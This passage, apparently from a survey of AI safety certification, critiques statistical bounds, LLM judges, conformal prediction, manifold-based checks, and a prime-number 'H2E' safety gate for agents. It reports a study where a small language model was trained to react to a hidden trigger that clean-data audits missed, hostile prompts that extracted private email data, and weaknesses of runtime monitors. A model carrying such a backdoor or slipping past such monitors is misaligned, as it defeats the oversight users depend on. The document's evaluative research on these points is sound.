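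A full prior distribution also contains many details that nobody really believes. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) warns that when there are few or no failures, these details can strongly affect the conclusion. It uses conservative Bayesian inference, which needs only a partial belief from the assessor, such as 80% confidence that the failure rate is below one in 1,000. The method then uses the prior that gives the least confidence after the tests, out of all those that fit this belief.

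In simple cases the worst prior is easy to find. Suppose the assessor is confident to degree θ that the failure rate is at most ε, and wants confidence c that it is at most a larger number p. The worst prior puts probability θ exactly at ε and the rest just above p, where a bad system is hardest to tell from a good one. The number of failure-free tests needed is then about

ln[ c(1 − θ) / ((1 − c)θ) ] / (p − ε).

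The next table applies this to a target of one failure in 10,000 demands with 95% confidence. Without a prior, the rule of three requires about 30,000 failure-free demands.

| Confidence before testing that the rate is at most 1 in 100,000 | Failure-free demands needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 57,000 |
| 50% | 33,000 |
| 90% | 8,300 |
| 95% | 0 |

Strong prior confidence cuts the testing by almost three quarters, and an assessor who is already 95% confident needs no tests at all. Weak confidence makes the requirement larger than the classical one. (The Bayesian figure, unlike the classical one, is a degree of belief about this particular system.)

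The saving is therefore justified only if the 90% is. If a development method has produced n adequate products in n attempts, and the assessor knew nothing else beforehand, the chance that the next is adequate is (n + 1)/(n + 2). Even ten successes in ten attempts give only 92%, and that figure holds only if the new product resembles the old ones. Littlewood and Strigini knew of no convincing way to measure that resemblance for software.

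Researchers on automated vehicles have reached different conclusions about how much road testing the method can save in practice, but these are compatible because the saving comes from the earlier evidence and not from the formula. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) says that high prior confidence could reduce road testing to a feasible amount, though each new software version would still need some. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) concludes that switching to Bayesian statistics does not by itself justify less driving.

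Later work has relaxed some restrictions. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) extends the conservative method to tests in which some failures occur. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes methods for applying evidence from one version of a vehicle's software to the next. These methods rely on assumptions, such as that the change improved the software. For a retrained neural network, that assumption would itself need evidence.

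### Language models and the choice of prompts

Language models' failure rates are often high enough to measure in percentages, so a few hundred tests can give a useful bound. Choosing the distribution to sample those tests from is harder. An aircraft's flight hours form a natural population to sample, but there is no comparable population of prompts. The tester has to construct one, and the certificate applies only to prompts drawn from it.

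QuaCer-C, a certifier for knowledge comprehension, draws its questions from a knowledge graph, a network of facts with entities as points and relations as links. A drug might be linked to the disease it treats, and the disease to a gene. The graphs cover general knowledge and medicine. Sampling parts of a graph at random gives an exact distribution over an enormous number of questions. If a model answered 200 of 250 sampled questions correctly, the Clopper-Pearson interval for its true score would be roughly 75% to 85%. The interval would apply to questions that the sampler builds from the graph, which may be harder or easier than those that doctors ask.

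The same idea works for conversations. In one specification, the points of the graph are questions meant to elicit harmful answers, and links join questions with similar meanings. A random path through the graph is a conversation in which each question leads naturally to the next. The certificate bounds the share of these conversations in which the model gives a harmful answer.

*Lumos* (Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues, 2025) turned this approach into a programming language. A Lumos program defines a graph, the probability of choosing each part of it, a template that turns the chosen part into a prompt, and a check on the answer. The language draws the prompts independently, which testers who write their own scripts can easily get wrong. It can also call other tools to produce images.

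The published results are mostly unfavorable. In driving scenes with a right turn in the rain, Chaudhary and colleagues found with high confidence that the vision-language model Qwen-VL gives a safe response at most 10% of the time. They also found with 95% confidence that Qwen-3 (4B), a small language model, has at least a 24% chance of revealing private email information under a distribution of hostile prompts. For the email result, they sampled prompts and used a second verifier to bound what the model may generate in reply to each one, so the bound does not depend on which reply the model happened to give.

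These bounds are more useful for rejecting a system than for approving one. If the test scenes are realistic, a model that fails 90% of the time on wet right turns is unfit to drive wherever wet right turns occur. A low failure rate would depend much more on the mixture of prompts. If a model fails on 1% of ordinary prompts and 50% of hostile ones, a valid certificate could give its overall failure rate as 1.5% when one prompt in 100 is hostile, or 25.5% when half are.

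Most evaluators use existing benchmarks and do not construct a distribution. *Cer-Eval* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to put valid error margins on benchmark scores while using fewer questions. An evaluator who keeps checking an ordinary 95% interval and stops when it looks good will eventually reach a wrong conclusion. Cer-Eval uses slightly wider intervals that hold at every stage simultaneously, so stopping early does not invalidate them. It also groups questions with similar results and draws more from the groups that contribute most to the uncertainty.

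Running all 14,042 multiple-choice questions in MMLU, one of the benchmarks, gives a margin of about one percentage point. For GPT-4o, Cer-Eval reached a margin of about 1.5 percentage points with 30 to 40% fewer questions on MMLU and on the mathematics benchmark MATH. On AlpacaEval, which compares written answers, it needed about 10% fewer.

The guarantee assumes that the benchmark is an independent random sample of the task, which the experiments did not test. Wang and colleagues counted an interval as correct if it contained the model's average over the whole benchmark, so their results show that part of a benchmark can predict the rest. The researchers leave the coverage step, the case in which the benchmark differs from real use, to future work.

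### When another model marks the answers

Every bound so far assumes that someone can tell a failure from a success. For free-form answers this requires human judgment, which is expensive, so evaluators increasingly use another language model as the judge. *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) analyzes how the judge's mistakes affect a certificate.

Suppose the judge flags a share t of the bad answers and wrongly flags a share f of the good ones. If the model's true failure rate is r, the judge flags a share

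f + (t − f) × r

of all answers. A lenient judge with t = 60% and f = 1% would flag only 4.8% of the answers of a model that fails 6.5% of the time. A tester who took those verdicts at face value and had a large enough sample would certify that the model fails less than 5% of the time. More judge-marked answers would make this wrong conclusion more certain. A strict judge with t = 90% and f = 10% causes the opposite error, because it flags 10% of the answers of a perfect model.

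The tester can fix this by converting the limit as well. With the strict judge, a true failure rate of 5% corresponds to a flagged share of 14%, so the tester should compare the flagged share with 14%. In practice nobody knows t and f exactly, so Feng and colleagues estimate them from a small set of answers that people have also marked, then lower the threshold to allow for the uncertainty in both estimates.

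This allowance can make certification harder with the judge than without it. If the strict judge has marked 10,000 answers and people have marked 1,000, Feng and colleagues' formula lowers the threshold from 14% to about 12.3%, and a model needs a true failure rate of about 2.9% to have an even chance of passing. With the 1,000 human marks alone, a rate of 3.9% would be enough. By the paper's criterion, for a model that truly fails 3% of the time, a judge that catches 90% of bad answers is worth using only if it wrongly flags fewer than about 1.6% of good ones.

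The method works better with looser limits. Feng and colleagues tested it in simulations with a limit of 25% and in experiments on toxic comments, hate speech and the safety of chatbot answers. The rate of false certificates stayed near the intended 5%, and good judges made it easier to certify good models. A related method, prediction-powered inference, usually did better, though it reveals less about the judge's errors.

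Feng and colleagues claim in their abstract to control false certificates at any sample size, but their theorem is weaker. It limits the probability of a false certificate to the chosen level plus an error term, which shrinks as the sample sizes grow, including the number of bad answers in the human-marked set. If people found only five bad answers, that term could be large. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that their approximations may lose precision when failures are rare, as they usually are in a system that is nearly safe enough to deploy. The estimates of t and f also apply only to one model and one distribution of prompts, since a new model may make mistakes that the same judge is more likely to miss.

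### Reading small probabilities from a fitted curve

Some researchers hope to certify very small failure rates from moderate samples by using more than a pass or a fail from each test. A classifier gives every label a confidence score, and the score of the best wrong label shows how close the classifier came to an error. Levy and Katz (2021), in *RoMA*, use these scores to estimate how often random small changes to an input cause a misclassification. The method works like this:

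1. Generate many random changes to one input, none larger than a set size.
2. Run the network on each and record the highest confidence it gives to any wrong label.
3. Use a goodness-of-fit test, the Anderson-Darling test, to check whether the scores follow a normal distribution (a bell curve). If they don't, apply a mathematical transformation and test again.
4. Calculate from the fitted curve the probability that a score exceeds the level at which it counts as an error.

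*gRoMA* (Levy, Yerushalmi and Katz, 2023) extends this to whole categories. The tool draws inputs from one category, such as pictures of pedestrians, runs RoMA on each one that the network classifies correctly, and averages the results. Hoeffding's inequality bounds the error from sampling only some of the inputs.

RoMA works well where researchers can check it. Levy, Ashrov and Katz, in *Statistical Runtime Verification for LLMs via Robustness Estimation* (2025), compared it with an exact algorithm on networks small enough for the exact algorithm to finish within 24 hours. The two methods' results agreed to within 1%.

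*Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) proposes using RoMA and gRoMA for legal certificates. It observes that laws such as the European Union's AI Act require high-risk systems to be safe without stating an acceptable failure rate or a way to measure one. Under the proposal, a public authority would set the acceptable failure probability and the range of input changes to cover. The developer would then use the tools to compute an upper bound on the failure rate, and anyone could repeat the test. The paper's worked example is an automatic emergency brake with a limit of one failure in a billion operating hours, tested against glare, lens scratches and sensor noise. The example includes no measured failure rate.

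The problem with RoMA is its last step, which extrapolates beyond the observed scores. Suppose 1,000 changed images give wrong-label scores with an average of 0.20 and a standard deviation of 0.05, and a score above 0.50 counts as an error. That threshold is six standard deviations above the average, and a normally distributed score has about a one-in-a-billion chance of exceeding it. But the highest of 1,000 such scores is typically only about 0.36. With no scores near 0.50, the estimate depends entirely on the assumption that the normal curve still fits there.

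A goodness-of-fit test cannot confirm this. If one change in 10,000, perhaps glare at a particular angle, makes the score jump to 0.90, and all other scores are exactly normal, there is a 90% chance that 1,000 samples include no such change. The test is then as likely to accept the sample as if the failures did not exist. The tester reports a failure rate of one in a billion, when the true rate is 100,000 times higher. The Anderson-Darling test gives extra weight to extreme values, but only to those in the sample. Without the assumption about the curve, the 1,000 samples support only the rule-of-three bound of 0.3% on the failure rate.

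Small errors in the fit also have large effects this far from the mean. Even if the curve really is normal, a true standard deviation 5% larger than the estimate makes the probability beyond 0.50 more than five times greater. An error of that size can easily happen with 1,000 samples.

The comparison with exact counting also does not show that RoMA can estimate failure rates as low as one in a billion, because an error of one percentage point is ten million times larger than such a rate. Levy and Perl cite another test, with typing errors, in which the scores failed the normality test but RoMA still came within 0.17 percentage points of the true robustness. That robustness was about 94%, so about 6% of the changes caused failures, which is often enough to measure well by simply counting them.

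Levy and Perl acknowledge that their method may certify an unsafe system, because sampling can miss a narrow but catastrophic weakness, and that it gives no formal guarantee when the scores are not normally distributed. One of their remedies is to narrow the range of changes until the scores pass the normality test. The resulting certificate would cover only conditions chosen to pass that test, which may differ from those on the road.

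The braking example has further problems. With Hoeffding's inequality, a margin of one in a billion at 99% confidence requires about 2.3 × 10^18 images. At a billion images a second, that would take 73 years, and each image requires its own run of RoMA. The limit is a rate per hour, but the tools estimate a probability per changed image, and a camera system may process tens of thousands of images an hour. gRoMA also starts from images the network already classifies correctly, so a braking system that failed to recognise one pedestrian in 20 in perfect conditions could still get a good score.

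The legal part of the proposal does not need RoMA. An authority could set an acceptable failure rate and a distribution of inputs in advance, then require an ordinary binomial certificate. This would be practical for limits of around one in 10,000 but not one in a billion. Fitting a curve to a moderate sample does not make it practical to certify the lower rate.

### Several environments at once

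A system tested at one hospital may be used at a hundred others with different patients. Wu and colleagues prove how many tests an evaluator needs to estimate average performance in each of m environments at once. The number must grow in proportion to m if the environments have nothing in common, but when they overlap, one test can count for several of them.

The measure of overlap compares each environment p with a shared sampling distribution q. The chi-squared divergence of p from q is the average, over inputs drawn from q, of

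(p(z)/q(z) − 1)²,

where p(z)/q(z) is how many times more common the input z is in the environment than in the shared sample. The chi-squared radius V is the largest divergence among the environments when q is the best possible choice. Wu and colleagues show that a number of tests proportional to (1 + V) × log(m/δ)/ε² is enough to estimate every environment's average to within ε, with probability at least 1 − δ.

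Suppose there are 40 types of case, and each of 100 hospitals sees a different set of 20, all equally often. The evaluator draws cases evenly from all 40 types. At any one hospital, half the types are twice as common as in this sample and the other half never occur, so the ratio is always 2 or 0. Its squared distance from 1 is therefore always 1, and V is at most 1. To estimate a hospital's error rate, the evaluator counts the errors on that hospital's 20 types, doubles the count, and divides by the total number of tests.

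With a margin of five percentage points and 95% confidence for all the hospitals together, Hoeffding's inequality requires 1,659 tests per hospital if each is tested separately, or 165,900 in total. The shared sample needs 6,636, one twenty-fifth as many. If the hospitals had no types of case in common, 1 + V would be 100 and sharing would not reduce the number of tests.

The saving is possible only if the evaluator knows how common each type of case is in every hospital, and if a case of a given type is equally difficult wherever it occurs. If one hospital's scanner produces blurrier images, the shared sample does not represent its cases. The theorem also covers only the listed environments, so the evaluator must describe the conditions of use to decide which environments to list.

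### Guarantees that hold on average

Conformal prediction certifies single predictions by attaching a set of possible answers to each one. A diagnostic system might return "pneumonia or bronchitis" with a guarantee that such sets contain the right answer at least 90% of the time. The method works with any model, but a poor one will produce large, unhelpful sets.

In the simplest version, the user takes 99 past cases that have known answers and were not used in training. The user scores how badly the model's prediction fits the right answer in each case, then finds the 90th smallest score. For a new case, the set includes every answer that scores no higher than that 90th score. If the new case comes from the same source as the old ones, its true answer's score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. There is therefore a 90% chance that it falls within the first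 90 places, in which case the set contains the right answer.

The argument holds only if the 100 cases are exchangeable, meaning every ordering of them is equally probable. Independent draws from one distribution satisfy this condition. Feng and colleagues mention it when they list conformal methods among the available guarantees.

The 90% is an average over cases, and the rate may be much lower for some groups. Suppose 90% of the patients are adults, whose sets contain the right diagnosis 95% of the time, and 10% are children, whose sets contain it only 45% of the time. The average is 90%, so the guarantee holds, but a child's doctor couldn't tell from it that the sets are less reliable for children. The 90% is also an average over possible samples of past cases. With 99 past cases, the true rate for a particular hospital will typically differ from 90% by about three percentage points.

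The guarantee no longer holds if the inputs change, even if the model stays the same. If the system moves to a hospital where half the patients are children, and performs as before within each age group, its sets will contain the right diagnosis only 70% of the time. A user who knew the new proportions could correct for them by reweighting the past cases, much as the evaluator did with the hundred hospitals. If the user doesn't know them, the system will keep producing sets labelled 90%, and the error will be noticed only when someone checks the diagnoses.

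## Certificates from the geometry of a model's data

Geometric methods try to warn users when a new input does not resemble the training data. Such a warning would have helped the hospital whose mix of patients changed. These methods treat every input as a point in space. The system accepts inputs close to its training examples and raises an alarm, or refuses to answer, when an input is far from all of them. A reliable alarm would help with the coverage step by identifying inputs that arise during use and that the certificate does not cover.

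### The manifold hypothesis

A greyscale picture of 64 by 64 pixels is a list of 4,096 numbers, or one point in a space of 4,096 dimensions. Nearly all the points in that space look like static on an old television. A test collection called dSprites contains pictures of simple shapes, such as a heart. Each picture of the heart depends on only four numbers: its size, its angle and its two coordinates. Koulakis and Seibold (2026), in *The Data Manifold under the Microscope*, treat these pictures as a four-dimensional surface inside the larger space. A small change in the four numbers moves the picture a short way along the surface. A manifold is a smooth surface like this one, which looks flat close up and can have many dimensions.

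The manifold hypothesis is the claim that real data lie near a manifold with far fewer dimensions than the space around it. *Testing the Manifold Hypothesis* (Fefferman, Mitter and Narayanan, 2013) attributes this to the physical laws that limit how data can vary. Photographs of a single object, for instance, vary with lighting and camera position. The paper cites a study which found that image patches of three by three pixels lie close to a two-dimensional surface in a nine-dimensional space.

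If the hypothesis is true, distance from the surface seems to measure what a model has learned. Training corrects a network's answers only on examples from the surface. Two networks that give the same answers everywhere on the surface can still give different answers away from it, so the answer to a distant input may depend on chance details of training.

However, a model can still be wrong about an input that resembles its training examples, as the CIFAR-10 networks were on many ordinary test pictures.

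The result also depends on the distance measure. If a pattern of thin black and white stripes shifts sideways by one stripe, every pixel flips. The two images are then very far apart in pixel space, though a person would hardly notice the change. Researchers therefore often measure distances between a model's embeddings of the inputs, but then the model's mistakes affect the distances. For example, if the model gives an ambulance and an ice-cream van the same embedding, the distance between them is zero.

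### What a test can show about the surface

A smooth curve can wind through any finite set of points, so every data set lies exactly on some manifold. The manifold hypothesis can be false only if it limits how large and how contorted the manifold may be. Fefferman and colleagues set a maximum for its volume V (length for a curve, area for a surface) and a minimum for its reach τ. The reach is the largest distance such that every point closer than that to the manifold has a single nearest point on it. A circle of radius 1 has a reach of 1, because its centre is equally close to every point on the circle. Two parallel sheets 0.2 apart have a reach of 0.1, because a point halfway between them is equally close to both. An input farther from the manifold than the reach can have several nearest points on it, and these may have different labels.

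Fefferman and colleagues proved that an algorithm can test the hypothesis from independent random samples. The researcher chooses a dimension d, the limits V and τ, and an error ε. With probability at least 1 − δ, the algorithm correctly reports one of two statements:

1. Some manifold with volume at most CV and reach at least τ/C has an average squared distance from the data of at most Cε.
2. No manifold with volume at most V/C and reach at least Cτ has an average squared distance from the data of at most ε/C.

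C is a constant that depends only on d. Both statements may be true, in which case either report is correct. If C were 10, the first report would allow a manifold ten times as large as the one the researcher asked about, with a tenth of its reach.

The number of samples does not depend on the number of pixels, which is the main achievement of the theorem. It grows in proportion to

(N × ln⁴(N/ε) + ln(1/δ)) / ε², where N = V × (1/τ^d + 1/(ετ)^(d/2)).

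With V = 1, τ = 0.1 and ε = 0.01, and ignoring the constant, this comes to about 200 billion samples for a two-dimensional manifold and about 10^15 for a four-dimensional one. The number of computing steps grows exponentially with the number of samples, so nobody could run the test at this size. Robinson, Dey and Chiang (2025), in *Token Embeddings Violate the Manifold Hypothesis*, add that Fefferman and colleagues do not give the values of key constants needed to use the test in practice.

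Even a positive result would concern only the average squared distance from the manifold. If one input in 10,000 lies at a distance of 1, it adds 0.0001 to that average. A data set could therefore pass while containing the rare, strange inputs that a safety engineer most wants to find.

The researcher must also choose a value for the reach, and *Effective Estimation of the Dimensions of a Manifold from Random Samples* (2022) notes that in practice one has little idea what the reach is. The paper tested its method for checking dimension on three data sets, of dimension 1, 2 and 3. The method never rejected the true dimension, but the one-dimensional data also passed the test for dimension 2, with an estimate of 1.59.

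Koulakis and Seibold find the same difficulty throughout the theory, whose guarantees often rest on constants that "cannot be directly checked or measured". They built families of pictures with known geometry so that researchers can at least calibrate their estimates. These families have at most four dimensions, and higher dimensions are much harder. Koulakis and Seibold cite a 2012 result by Genovese and colleagues that the largest gap between a true manifold and an estimate from n noisy samples cannot, in the worst case, shrink faster than n^(−2/(2+d)), where d is the manifold's dimension. Even at that rate, halving the error takes eight times as much data in four dimensions and about 2,000 times as much in 20.

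### Tokens that do not fit

Robinson and colleagues designed a test that does run on real models. It examines the embeddings of a language model's tokens before the model has processed any context, and measures how the number of neighbours around each token grows with distance. Doubling the radius of a circle on a flat sheet quadruples the number of evenly spread points inside it, and doubling the radius of a ball in a solid block multiplies the number by eight. Plotted against the radius on logarithmic scales, the count forms a straight line whose slope is the dimension. If the embeddings lie on a manifold, the slope around each token should stay constant out to the reach. The test rejects the manifold hypothesis at a token if the slope changes by more than chance would explain.

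They also tested a looser structure, a fibre bundle, which allows the slope to fall as the radius grows. A rope, for example, is three-dimensional up close but looks like a one-dimensional line from further away. A rising slope does not fit this structure either.

| Model | Tokens | Manifold rejected at | Fibre bundle rejected at |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 50,257 | 68 tokens | 12 (small radii), 7 (larger radii) |
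| Llemma 7B | 32,016 | 33 tokens | 0 and 1 |
| Mistral 7B | 32,016 | 40 tokens | 1 and 2 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 50,254 | 54 tokens | 0 and 0 |

These rejections amount to about one token in 1,000, which is also the significance level. Without a correction for the number of tests, chance alone would produce about 50 rejections in GPT-2 and 32 in Mistral, so the counts would be weak evidence. Robinson and colleagues state that their p-values do account for multiple testing. Even if they did not, the main conclusion would hold, because one genuine irregularity is enough to show that the whole set is not a manifold with the assumed reach, and in each model the smallest p-value multiplied by the number of tokens is about 1% or less.

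The estimated dimension also varies widely from token to token, whereas a connected manifold has the same dimension everywhere. In GPT-2, the middle half of the small-radius estimates runs from 20 to 531.

The weak point is the assumed reach, which Robinson and colleagues chose by inspecting graphs for a random sample of tokens. A slope change is evidence against a manifold only if it occurs within the true reach. If the true reach is smaller than assumed, the embeddings might still lie on a manifold, though one with very sharp bends. Distance would still be a poor certificate, because distances along such a surface are unstable.

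The test also does not confirm a manifold at the other 99.9% of tokens. Robinson and colleagues call a failure to reject "uninformative". For example, two flat sheets that cross along a line do not form a manifold, since no point on the line has a flat neighbourhood. A ball centred on the line contains twice as many points as it would on a single sheet, but the number still quadruples when the radius doubles. The slope is therefore 2 at every radius, as on a plane, so the test does not reject the crossing point. *Testing the variety hypothesis* (2025) considers a wider class of shapes, the solution sets of polynomial equations, which can include such crossings, and derives how many samples a test for these shapes would need.

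Many of the irregular tokens are fragments of words or can appear only at the start of a word. Some have several meanings, such as "monitor", which can be a noun or a verb. Robinson and colleagues expect prompts that contain irregular tokens to get less stable answers. They prove that under certain conditions typical transformers carry the irregularities through to their output, and estimate that Mistral and Pythia meet these conditions. They leave experiments on the models' answers to future work.

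### Proofs about what a generator can draw

Geometry has been more useful for writing specifications. A generative model, a network that turns a few numbers into a picture, can define a larger region than the tiny changes to single pictures described earlier. Its possible outputs form a low-dimensional surface, so a verifier can search the few numbers instead of thousands of pixels.

In 2021, Sydney Katz and colleagues at Stanford University applied this idea to a network that steers a taxiing aircraft from camera images. They trained a generator to draw the view from the aircraft, given its distance from the centre line, its heading and extra numbers for other variation in the image. They then joined the generator to the controller to form one network that maps the aircraft's position to a steering command. For each small range of positions, a verifier bounded the possible commands, and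 a model of the aircraft's motion turned these into bounds on where it could go next. They used these bounds to prove that the controller keeps the aircraft on the runway and guides it towards the centre.

The proof holds for every image the generator can produce, but it does not cover a wet runway or the shadow of another aircraft if the generator never learned to produce them. Katz and colleagues acknowledged this and proposed a recall measure of how well the generator captures the range of plausible images.

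Even with a high recall score, the coverage step would need a proof for every picture within some distance r of the generator's output, because a real photograph almost never matches a generated one exactly. It would also need a check of how many real photographs lie within r of the picture generated for the same position. If 300 random photographs all did, the rule of three would give 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of photographs from the same source lie outside the region the proof covers. Running the controller on the same 300 photographs and finding no wrong commands would give the same bound on the rate of individual wrong commands. The proof adds a guarantee about long sequences of commands inside the region, which 300 separate tests cannot give.

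The 2026 verification competition contained related problems. One benchmark for distribution shift, with 72 questions, is based on an approach that Haoze Wu and colleagues published in 2022. They train a generator on examples of a real change in the data, then verify that a classifier's answer stays the same under every version of the change that the generator can produce. Ladner and colleagues list 792 inputs for the competition network, eight more than the 784 pixels of an MNIST digit. The extra inputs control the change. This is more realistic than altering each pixel by a fixed amount, but the changes the generator can produce depend on its training examples.

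In another benchmark, a generator draws a road scene with a vehicle at a requested distance. The generator takes only five inputs, the distance and four numbers that vary the surroundings, although the benchmark's networks have up to 68 million parameters. A second network, the discriminator, estimates the distance from the generated picture, and a proof of the specification shows that this estimate stays close to the requested distance. Because the two networks were trained together, the estimate could match the requested distance even if the vehicle in the picture appears nearer or farther away.

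### Regions of sentences

Text is harder to handle because sentences do not change smoothly into one another. The competition's safeNLP benchmark consists of 1,080 questions about a sentence classifier with about 4,000 parameters. Another model first converts each sentence into an embedding of 30 numbers, and the proof does not cover that model. The benchmark came out of 2024 work by Marco Casadio and colleagues, who draw a box around the embeddings of a sentence and its rephrasings, then try to prove that the classifier gives every point in the box the same label.

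Casadio and colleagues use the term "embedding gap" for the mismatch between such a region and the sentences it is supposed to represent. A box that is too small contains only the original sentence, as with the attention certificates for GPT-2. A larger box may contain sentences with a different meaning, and a proof that they all get the same label would then certify a mistake. They recommend that researchers report how often this happens.

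High-dimensional boxes also contain a lot of empty space. If the valid rephrasings filled a ball in 30 dimensions, the smallest box around it would have about 50 trillion times its volume. A verifier could therefore reject a good classifier because of a counterexample in the box's corners that matches no sentence. An unforeseen rephrasing might also fall outside the box, so the number of new human-written paraphrases that fall inside is a better guide to coverage than the box's size.

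### Distance as an alarm

An alarm for unfamiliar inputs doesn't need an exact region. The simplest detectors measure the distance from a new input's embedding to its nearest neighbours among the training examples and raise an alarm if it exceeds a threshold. Conformal prediction can set the threshold. For example, a user can measure this distance for 99 familiar inputs held back from training and use the 95th-smallest as the threshold. Another familiar input from the same source then has at most a 5% chance of triggering the alarm.

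This certifies the rate of false alarms. Failing to flag an unfamiliar input is the more dangerous error, and the 99 familiar inputs provide no evidence about how often that happens. In the 2023 edition of OpenOOD, a standard benchmark, a nearest-neighbour detector for a network trained on ImageNet photographs ranked a clearly different picture as stranger than a familiar one roughly 90% of the time. For new kinds of object that resembled the familiar ones, it did so only about 70% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing.

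Rare hazards also produce few true alarms. Suppose a detector catches 90% of unfamiliar inputs and falsely flags 5% of familiar ones, and one input in 1,000 is unfamiliar. Among 100,000 inputs, it will raise about 90 true alarms and 5,000 false ones. A doctor who receives these alarms will probably start to ignore them.

Learning the whole distribution of the data is not a reliable way to detect inputs unlike the training data. In 2019, Eric Nalisnick and colleagues reported that generative models trained on CIFAR-10 photographs of animals and vehicles gave a higher probability to pictures of house numbers than to the CIFAR-10 photographs. A detector that rejected only improbable pictures would have accepted the house numbers.

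Zhen Fang and colleagues asked in 2022 whether any learning method could solve the problem in general. The learner sees only familiar examples and must do nearly as well as the best possible detector, whatever the unfamiliar inputs turn out to be. Fang and colleagues proved that no method can do this if familiar and unfamiliar inputs may overlap. A simple case shows why:

1. Familiar inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so the training data look the same in both of the following situations.
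2. In the first situation, all unfamiliar inputs lie between 2 and 3. The best detector accepts everything from 0 to 1 and makes no errors.
3. In the second, all unfamiliar inputs lie between 0 and 0.1. The best detector rejects that range, which costs it 10% of the familiar inputs but catches every unfamiliar one.
4. The learner cannot tell which situation it is in. If it accepts the range from 0 to 0.1, it misses every unfamiliar input in the second situation. If it rejects the range, it turns away familiar inputs for no reason in the first.

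More training data would not help, because the data contain no information about the unfamiliar inputs. This problem arises, for example, when a blood test gives the same readings for a known illness and a new one.

Fang and colleagues also proved that detection can be impossible even when there is no overlap, if the learner's set of possible detectors is too limited. But they found conditions under which it is possible, for instance when there are finitely many possible inputs and the set of detectors is rich enough. As with the theorems on testing, someone has to use knowledge of the application to justify these conditions.

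### The competence envelope

*Prediction certification cannot replace explanation certification* (Shakhovska, Izonin and Mitoulis, 2026) proposes certifying a range of operating conditions instead of individual inputs. This range, the "competence envelope", covers the conditions under which a model's predictions and explanations are both reliable. The conditions include how far the data have drifted, how scarce training examples were, whether anyone has tampered with the data, and how much computing power is available. The method measures drift by training a second classifier to tell new inputs from old ones, not by measuring distance to a manifold. The more accurate this classifier is, the more the inputs have changed.

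Their argument for checking explanations uses the geometry of the data. Two models can be identical except that one gives a large weight to an extra input. If that input is zero in all the certification data, the data lie on a flat surface where the two models agree exactly, so every measure of their predictions on those data is the same for both. In a synthetic test, the altered model's accuracy fell from 82% to 41% once the extra input became active. Someone who read the weights could have seen the difference beforehand.

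Examining a model's explanations of its answers can fail to reveal a hidden trigger. Shakhovska and colleagues trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, to respond to a hidden trigger phrase. Adding the phrase nearly always changed the model's answer, while conformal coverage on clean data stayed at 88 to 90%. An audit of the model's explanations on the same clean data also did not reveal the trigger, because none of the inputs contained it.

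One test of real drift used a classifier trained to predict which messages people will forward most, based on messages posted in January 2026 in eleven Telegram channels about the war in Ukraine. Its conformal prediction sets had a target coverage of 90%. Actual coverage fell from 93% in January to 82% by May, and the share of confident but wrong answers rose from 2% to 9%.

Shakhovska and colleagues state that drift violates exchangeability, which the conformal guarantee requires, and they report the later coverage figures only as measurements. The envelope's formal guarantee therefore covers conditions like those in January, or changes within known limits that a user can correct for, but not the conditions in May. Measuring coverage in May also requires correct answers for the May messages, which a user often has to wait for.

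A separate monitor, which does not require the correct answers, combines the drift measure, the stability of the explanations and the model's uncertainty. When the Telegram model answered only the 70% of messages that the monitor rated safest, its error rate fell from 29% to 23%. When it answered only the half rated safest, the error rate fell to 19%. The improvement is worthwhile for a system that can pass difficult cases to a person, although nearly one answer in five was still wrong.

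On a second data set, Reddit posts about climate, the monitor's yearly ratings had a rank correlation of 0.90 with the model's errors. If the comparison covers the five years from 2019 to 2023, the two rankings differ only by swapping two years with adjacent ranks. Random rankings would match at least that well about 4% of the time. The result is encouraging, but five years are too few to show how reliably the monitor predicts failures.

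### A safety threshold from prime numbers

A series of preprints from 2026 makes a much stronger claim for geometry. Their author, Frank Morales Aguilera, proposes a safety gate called H2E, for "Human-to-Expert", that would certify each action of an AI agent with no probability of error. He objects to ordinary filters because they let some harmful actions through, which is a reasonable complaint about systems that control aircraft or money. Morales Aguilera's first *H2E Sheriff* preprint (April 2026) describes the basic design:

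1. A vision model turns the state of the environment into a list of numbers.
2. A language model's internal values provide a second list, which represents the action it intends.
3. The gate transforms the second list with a matrix built from the first 50 zeros of the Riemann zeta function, a function closely connected with the prime numbers.
4. It calculates a score from how closely the two lists point in the same direction. If the score is below a fixed threshold, the gate shuts the process down and allows no retry.

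If a gate outside the language model applies a fixed rule and logs every decision, an investigator can reproduce its decisions, because the same inputs always give the same result. But a fixed rule can approve the same harmful action every time, so the safety claim depends on whether high-scoring actions are safe.

According to Morales Aguilera's second *H2E Sheriff* preprint (May 2026), the threshold comes from the first six primes and nothing else. *H2E Sheriff V3* (2026) gives the calculation:

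threshold = 1 − (1 − 1/√2)(1 − 1/√3)(1 − 1/√5)(1 − 1/√7)(1 − 1/√11)(1 − 1/√13) = 0.9785.

The preprint interprets the product as energy lost and the threshold as energy retained, and presents their sum of 1 as a conservation law. They add up to 1 because the threshold is defined as 1 minus the product. The calculation uses no accident records, dose limits or measurements of harm.

Morales Aguilera considers this an advantage because nobody has tuned the threshold to suit a particular system. But the number of primes is still a choice, and it changes the gate's decisions. Seven primes would give a threshold of 0.9837, and eight would give 0.9875. In *H2E Sheriff V3*, the gate approves a valve adjustment for a spacecraft's oxygen supply that scores 0.985, which it would have stopped with eight primes. As the number of primes grows, the threshold approaches 1, so with enough primes the gate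 would stop any given action that scores below 1.

*A Unified Spectral Framework* (2026), posted on 10 May, gives the threshold as 0.9583 and also says that it comes from primes. By 15 May, the threshold had risen to 0.9785. In *H2E Sheriff V3*, an action that scores 0.968514 is stopped. That score would have cleared the earlier threshold, although the preprints also calculate the score differently.

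The version of 18 May, *H2E* (2026), reports a score of 0.9995 in both of its test scenarios, which its own formula cannot produce. The formula multiplies the alignment of the two lists by 0.9785. The alignment is a cosine, which cannot exceed 1, so the score cannot exceed 0.9785, and only perfect alignment would reach the threshold. If 0.9995 is the alignment before the multiplication, the score is 0.9780, and the gate should have stopped the action.

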